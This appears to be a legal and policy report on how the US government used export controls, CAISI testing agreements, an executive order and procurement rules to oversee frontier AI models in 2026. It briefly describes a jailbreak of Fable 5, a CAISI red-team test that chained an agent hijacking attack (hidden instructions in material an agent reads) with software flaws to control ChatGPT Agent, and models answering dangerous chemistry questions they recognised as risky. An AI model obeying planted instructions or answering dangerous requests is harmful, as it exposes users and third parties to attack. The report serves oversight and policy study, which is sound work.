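Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026). This included foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*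 (2026).

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost access to it, but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

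The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up minor, already known vulnerabilities, and complained that officials had provided only verbal evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays his account that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

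On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask which evaluations supported the decision, who had carried them out, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes him as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide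 the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

### What changed in those 18 days

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the most detailed account of the technical work. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

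Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, the case for an emergency order looks weaker. But safeguards can be strong overall and still have a hole worth closing, and Anthropic had an interest in presenting the hole as small.

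Anthropic also made three commitments, which Lutnick listed in his letter of 30 June: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. When he announced the end of the controls, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

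### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

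Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Russians. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so a narrower order would be easy to evade. Section 4817 is broader, but it covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment.

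Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). He said "is informed" letters did not require it. That answer is reasonable for section 744.22 but poor for section 4817.

There is also the more basic question of what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein separates three possibilities:

| Possible export | Argument for controlling it | Whom a control would reach |
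|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model | Foreign recipients of a copy and foreign employees with access, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous outputs | An answer may contain information needed to develop or use something BIS already controls, such as cyberattack tools | Foreign users who receive such answers |
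| Access to the running model | Using the model might count as receiving its technology | All foreign users |

The order covered access, and that part has the weakest legal support. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software is not an export if the user does not download it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power. The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick sent his letter.

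Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the government might make, which is that remote access can leak some of what makes a model valuable through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule covers human-readable source code but not the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the compiled version. If that risk does not make sharing compiled software a deemed export, the essay argues, the risk of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 one either.

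A control on dangerous outputs would be easier to defend, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the model's safeguards could not block those outputs. The legality of such a ban would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. A short suspension is hard to challenge because the government can lift it before a judge rules.

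### Testing as a condition of a licence

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and can suspend or revoke one under the procedures in its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. There is a precedent for requiring hardware tests. When BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, one condition was that an independent laboratory in the United States first verify the chips' performance.

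A similar scheme for models could work in four steps:

1. BIS publishes a rule that models above a stated level of cyberattack capability need a licence for foreign access.
2. A developer applies before release and gives CAISI or an approved independent evaluator access to the model and its safeguards.
3. BIS grants the licence on condition that the developer fixes serious flaws and repeats the tests after major updates.
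4. If the developer skips a test, BIS can penalise it or withdraw the licence.

This would make testing a legal duty, which section 705 of the Defense Production Act probably cannot do. For the first step, Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Using it would give every developer the same published threshold, whereas Anthropic learned of its licence requirement three days after release.

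The scheme works only if foreign users' access counts as an export, because BIS can attach conditions to a licence only where one is required. The tests would also have to concern risks from foreign users. Tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons would qualify, but tests of how a chatbot treats American teenagers would not.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The declaration allows the President to freeze property and prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a similar order could stop American developers from serving particular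 companies or whole countries. The Act does not cover a sale by an American developer to an American customer if no foreign country or national has an interest in it.

Congress has also barred the President from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because users were exchanging videos and other such materials across borders. A developer could similarly argue that the exemption covers a model's answers. But the Treasury Department, which administers sanctions, interprets the exemption as covering only material that exists at the time of the transaction. A chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks, so the Treasury could plausibly argue that the answer isn't exempt. The Export Control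 Reform Act contains no such exemption, which is one reason IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the June order, according to Harvard Law Review.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets the President "regulate" imports, but six justices held that this does not include the power to tax them. The ruling leaves intact the power to block foreign transactions, which the Act grants explicitly, but it would be a serious obstacle to charging developers a fee under the Act to fund safety tests. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, even though the case involved foreign trade and a declared emergency. An attempt to build a general licensing system for AI on IEEPA would probably meet the same objection.

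### Foreign technology and cloud customers

Two sets of Commerce Department measures rest on IEEPA. Under the first, which began with a 2019 executive order, the department can prohibit transactions involving information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could similarly ban a Chinese AI model or app, or allow its use only on certain conditions, which might include a security test. It could not use the power on an American model merely because it was dangerous.

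The second concerns customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The department proposed a rule to do this in January 2024. The rule would also have made them report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks, as President Biden's 2023 order required. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks still have a legal basis because Trump's 2021 order did not depend on Biden's.

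BIS has since turned to export controls. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is far less than the clusters that train frontier models. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres will have to collect information about their customers, since a supplier that cannot get this information must treat its absence as a warning sign.

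The new rule treats the chips as the export and takes into account who will use them remotely. It therefore avoids the legal difficulty in the Anthropic order, but it does not address whether a model is safe.

### The case for and against using export controls for safety

The best argument for the June order is that a mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than a mistaken decision not to act. Suspending a harmless model does real harm to its users, but officials can restore it in days. Nobody can undo the break-ins that foreign intelligence services may carry out with a dangerous model left available. The warning came from a company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success, and according to Sacks, Anthropic had turned down a request to act voluntarily. Within 18 days the government had obtained a better safeguard and promises of closer cooperation. No other power described so far could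 have worked as quickly.

This argument is weaker if Anthropic's tests were right, because attackers could have got the same help from models that stayed online. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and fix vulnerabilities, although the reported jailbreak involved Fable 5. The government may have had separate concerns about Mythos 5, since Semafor reported that officials thought some partners were too closely linked to China.

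The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises the order mainly for its unpredictability. Ten days earlier, the President had told agencies to set up a voluntary process for testing models, in which the Commerce Department would only be consulted. The department acted before that process could have started. Developers could reasonably conclude that cooperating with the official testers would not protect them from a sudden order by other officials. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set the testing standards and make clear who is accountable, but it does not object to the government having leverage to slow or stop a release.

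Kessler described the power as a backstop. S&P Global reported that he told the House committee BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypassed the voluntary process, and that companies now knew this. That threat may do more to encourage testing than any licence BIS issues, but it also supports the charge that the voluntary process is licensing in practice.

However, the power leaves a large gap in domestic safety. It does not cover an American who uses a model to attack an American hospital, or a model that causes harm while only US citizens are working with it. The June order affected users in the United States mainly because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If developers build reliable nationality checks, they could comply with the next order by blocking only foreign users, leaving the same flawed model available to Americans.

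## Government testing before release, by agreement

Developers can also agree to let the government test their models, without a subpoena or a licence requirement. CAISI has run tests on this basis since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump directed agencies to set up a separate programme in which the NSA has the leading role. The White House decided not to publish the programme's rules.

### The legal basis of CAISI's agreements

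NIST, CAISI's parent agency, needs no special power to test a model that a developer agrees to share. Its founding statute directs it to develop measurements and standards and to work with industry on them. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 expanded its duties to include researching how to measure AI systems and developing best practices and voluntary standards for making them trustworthy. Neither statute empowers NIST to demand a model, penalise a company that withholds one, or delay a release.

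The Commerce Department created CAISI to carry out these functions, so a Secretary of Commerce can change its mission without a vote in Congress. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, when he dropped the name "AI Safety Institute" and shifted its focus towards national security and American competitiveness.

One option for CAISI is the cooperative research and development agreement, which Congress created in 1986. It allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, to joint research with a company. The laboratory may not disclose the company's trade secrets, and it can keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. These protections make companies more willing to share unreleased products, but they limit what the public learns.

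CAISI has a research agreement of this kind with Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models. The partnership began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that the models often recognised that a question could have a dangerous use but answered it anyway.

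CAISI's original agreements with developers were looser. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these as not legally binding. The government therefore could not have sued either company if it had stopped sharing its models.

### From two developers to five

Under the memoranda, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the two developers.

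On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, cites no statute and does not include Meta or Nvidia, which also develop frontier models.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

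### What the tests have found

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user, so that CAISI's staff could learn how the system worked. In a 2025 security test, they then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI quickly changed the product in response.

OpenAI's protections at first seemed to make these vulnerabilities useless. The testers got past them by adding an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI system will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. The company had an interest in reporting a success, but its account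 is specific, and outsiders found a flaw that its own staff had missed.

CAISI has published more detailed results on Chinese models. Its 21-page evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 covers mathematics, software engineering, science and cyberattacks. CAISI concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was well behind the best closed American models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model and put the gap at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

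In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates the model significantly below the most recent frontier models. In one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

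Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This is good evidence that the model can sometimes carry out such an attack alone against a weakly defended network. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

CAISI did not need the developers' agreement to evaluate these two models, because anyone can test a model that is on the market. Lutnick also publicised the Kimi K3 result as proof of American leadership. For American models tested under the agreements, the public mostly has to rely on the developers' accounts, as it did when Anthropic described CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards.

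### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to write a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for access to models before release.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Government side | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which consult NIST and White House officials |
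| Subject | National security capabilities and risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Models | Whatever the developer agrees to share | "Covered frontier models", above a classified threshold |
| Access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

Before Trump signed the order, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order largely settled this in the spy agencies' favour. It also gave CISA a formal role. But in April, CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that CAISI and the NSA were already using (Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026)).

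The agencies must set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. Grammatically, "such a determination" could refer to the choice of threshold alone. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets it as also covering the designation of individual models, which makes more practical sense because somebody has to apply the threshold. Cooley contrasts the classified test with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for categorizing AI systems are public.

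Developers can ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". This period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before its public release. For example, if a developer plans to release a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start testing on 1 September. The order sets no minimum time between the partner release and the public release. It requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

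Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order gives no criteria for becoming one. The purpose is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Other parts of the order direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI tools for defence, and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

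Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite section 3 as the basis for a licence, but they can still use other powers, and section 5 expressly preserves their authority under existing law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not contradict the letter of section 3(c).

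Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could not sue under the order if officials kept access for 40 days or gave its rivals an earlier release, although it might have a claim under a contract or another law.

The order contains no test for biological weapons or for models that evade human control, and it provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. It adds that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target for hackers.

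### The 90-day draft

In May the White House weighed several options, including a formal government review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that some officials wanted the government to have first access to models without the power to block their release. A draft order that month set a 90-day review period. Trump abandoned that draft, according to Tom's Hardware, and the order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days. A White House spokeswoman called the final version a "common-sense approach", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

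The longer period would have given testers time to repeat experiments and check that fixes worked, and given infrastructure operators more warning. It would also have hurt developers commercially, because a rival can release a better model within three months. Ball and Frazier proposed only two or three weeks in the article they published before the order. Thirty days is enough for an experienced team with a ready set of tests, but not for a team that must first obtain clearances, computing power and staff.

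### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that agencies had finished the framework by the deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The order classified only the benchmarking process, and officials did not claim that the framework itself was classified. One official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

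Officials met developers the next day to go through the text. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Participants had sent edits to an earlier draft but could not scan or photograph the final document, so they have had to work partly from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Axios' sources said the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before release.

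The same outlet's sources said a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. So a developer whose model is just behind the leaders can't tell on its own whether the framework covers that model.

The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed model of the same capability. One argument for the exclusion is that open models have so far been less capable, as the results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest. Another is that government review could slow the worldwide spread of American open models, which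 the administration wants, as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do well on known questions, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows how to exploit. These reasons don't apply to the length of the review, the procedure for choosing partners or the rules on conflicts of interest. By early September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

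Little is known about how agencies have used the framework since. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models" and described extensive talks with leading developers, but he did not name the companies taking part (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)). The government has not published a list of designated models or said whether testing under the framework has led to changes in any model.

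### How voluntary the testing is

A developer can legally refuse to provide its model under the framework and release it anyway. But it cannot decline the designation, according to Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. He said the NSA applies the designation using a test that companies cannot see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The order attaches no penalty to the label. But if the label became known, customers and insurers might treat the model as dangerous, and officials could use it as evidence when deciding whether to impose export controls. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model received the label.

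Developers have good reasons to take part. The NSA may know about attacks that they do not. Ball and Frazier add that a company would not want headlines saying it had bypassed federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks. A programme can still be voluntary under such pressure, since companies often accept outside checks to protect their reputations.

Pressure from officials who can restrict a product is more serious. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

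OpenAI made these changes before the framework existed, and they went further than the order's text. The order provides for government access and a joint choice of early partners, but not for officials to approve the date of a public release. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose access to its own product overnight.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary framework is in practice a licensing system. It accepts that no single measure amounts to a licence, but argues that the measures together have that effect because the administration sets the standards for new models, influences who gets them early, and decides when the public can have them. It also argues that the threat of export controls makes refusal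 too risky.

The article warns mainly about abuse. With secret criteria, an administration could make one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. A President could also restrict one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which he or his family had invested. The article does not claim that any of this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It calls on Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

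Ball and Frazier argue for voluntary testing on different grounds. They think a compulsory system would probably fail in court, and that the government can get most of the benefit without one. In their plan, CAISI would test a model for a fixed period and share any serious danger with CISA. CISA would then decide whether a significant cyber incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, it could draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help local governments and companies find weaknesses and protect their networks. The developer could still release the model on schedule.

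Ball and Frazier wanted CAISI to run the tests and to base its conclusions on "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations", but the order gives the central decision to an intelligence agency and classifies the benchmark. Their argument is therefore a good defence of voluntary testing in general but a much weaker one of this framework. They also tell developers that cooperation is the best way to avoid a mandatory system, so their plan also involves some implicit pressure.

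A refusal would provide the most useful evidence on the charge that this testing amounts to licensing. If a developer with a covered model declined access, released the model on its planned date and suffered no retaliation, the charge would be much weaker. If the Commerce Department responded with an export restriction and could not point to a specific danger, the charge would be close to proven. A restriction based on a demonstrated danger would be harder to interpret, as the dispute over Fable 5 shows.

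Records of ordinary cases would also help if they showed when each developer planned to release a model, when testing ended, what officials asked for, and whether the developer waited for their approval before release. Comparing how the government handled models with similar test results would show whether it treated companies differently. Congress could request this information confidentially, without publishing the test questions.

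Evidence from June and July 2026 supports the Center for American Progress's claim that officials influenced the release of at least two leading models without a published standard. Open models are exempt and no law requires a developer to wait for approval, so calling this a licensing system goes too far. But for the few companies with the strongest closed models, it may differ little from licensing in practice.

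### CAISI's money, leadership and independence

CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A figure of $15 million also circulates, but its origin is unclear. The lower figure matches what Congress set aside for the institute in 2024, so it is the better one to use. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

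The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. UK AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. Like CAISI, it has no general power to compel access to models, so the comparison suggests that CAISI is small because of political choice rather than because it relies on agreements. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

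CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, was in charge when CAISI announced the May agreements, but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. Developers share their most sensitive products partly on trust, which is harder to build when the director keeps changing.

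In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd sent a letter asking about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July, so any such instruction had exceptions or had not fully taken effect. In August, members of Congress asked why the public reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre was no longer publishing its research.

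The halt did not cover guidance. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. But without published test results, outside researchers cannot check CAISI's methods, and customers cannot compare its findings with a developer's claims. UK AISI was still publishing its own analyses in July.

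Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of closer ties think the centre could gain more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice because publication has been halted.

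### Proposals for strengthening the order

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. She proposes two changes that would keep the order's basic design.

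Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, under long-term government contracts. The centres already have secure facilities and relevant staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use after an assessment.

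NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, such as running critical infrastructure. A hospital network or water company could then see whether it qualified, and an unexplained exclusion would be easier to challenge politically.

Liu's assessors would be independent of developers but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and the NSA sponsors one of the centres she names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre could catch technical errors but would be poorly placed to resist pressure from the NSA, its main customer. A different sponsor, or a requirement to give written dissents to Congress, would help.

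An outside assessment would also be hard to fit into a review of at most 30 days. The assessors could do most of their work earlier by checking the benchmark itself, then check only the results for each new model during the review. Published partner criteria would cost much less and would not delay testing, and agencies could adopt them without a new statute or executive order.

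## Conditions on what the government buys

A developer can release a model without sharing it with CAISI or the NSA, but an agency can refuse to buy a model that nobody has tested. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it deals with them, much as a private business can. An agency can therefore make a test report a term of the contract without having any power to regulate AI, and a company that dislikes the term can sell to someone else.

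Congress has limited this freedom. Agencies must normally let companies compete for contracts, and a 1994 statute directs them to prefer commercial products and, where practicable, the terms that private buyers use. A safety condition that no private customer asks for is harder to reconcile with that preference.

### The Procurement Act and the vaccine mandate

A President who wants the same condition in every agency's contracts usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 (the Procurement Act). It lets him set policies he "considers necessary" to carry out the Act, which aims for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let President Carter require large contractors to follow wage and price guidelines. The court found that this requirement had a "sufficiently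 close nexus" with economy and efficiency because it would probably lower the prices the government paid.

President Biden stretched the Act further in September 2021, when he ordered agencies to make contractors vaccinate their staff against COVID-19. The government argued that healthy workers would finish federal projects on time. Three appeals courts ruled against the mandate, for different reasons:

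- The Sixth Circuit held that the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing, and doesn't let the President make contractors' own workforces more efficient.
- The Eleventh Circuit pointed out that Congress usually authorises particular contract conditions in specific statutes, which would be unnecessary if the President could add any condition he liked.
- The Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine and found no clear authorisation for so large a measure.

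The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023, but Biden revoked it the next month, and the court later vacated its decision as moot. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. Appeals courts then split again over Biden's minimum wage for contractors, so the limits of the president's power under the Act are still uncertain.

For AI, the legally safest conditions describe the product. An agency can use a test of a model it is about to deploy to learn whether the model is worth buying, and it hardly needs the Procurement Act to require one. A presidential requirement that contractors have all their models audited, including those the government never uses, would be much closer to the vaccine mandate. A condition on security at the developer's own offices falls in between, because an agency could argue that a thief who copied the model's weights would learn how to attack the government's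 version.

The First Amendment also limits these conditions. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS abroad, the Supreme Court held that the government can decide what its money pays for, but cannot use that money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. Under the same principle, an agency can ask a developer for a safety report, but it would have a weak legal case if it asked the company to endorse the administration's AI policy.

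### The White House purchasing memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" systems, meaning those whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. An agency that can't inspect the model can test it by sending queries, or give the seller test data and ask for the results.

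M-25-22 covers purchasing and has applied to new solicitations since around the start of October 2025. It tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring a system, require notice before the seller adds new AI features, and bar the seller from training on non-public government data without consent. It exempts national security systems.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed on 11 December 2025. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Sellers may have to provide an acceptable use policy, model documentation, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Agencies should treat the requirements as material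 to payment, so they can end a contract for default if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

None of the three memoranda requires sellers to test whether their AI systems could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But M-26-04 shows how fast the government can turn a policy goal into a contract term, and an administration that cared as much about dangerous capabilities could use the same method.

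### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government use to buy technology. It issued its AI clause (552.239-7001) on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. GSA used a "class deviation", a departure from its own acquisition rules that works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

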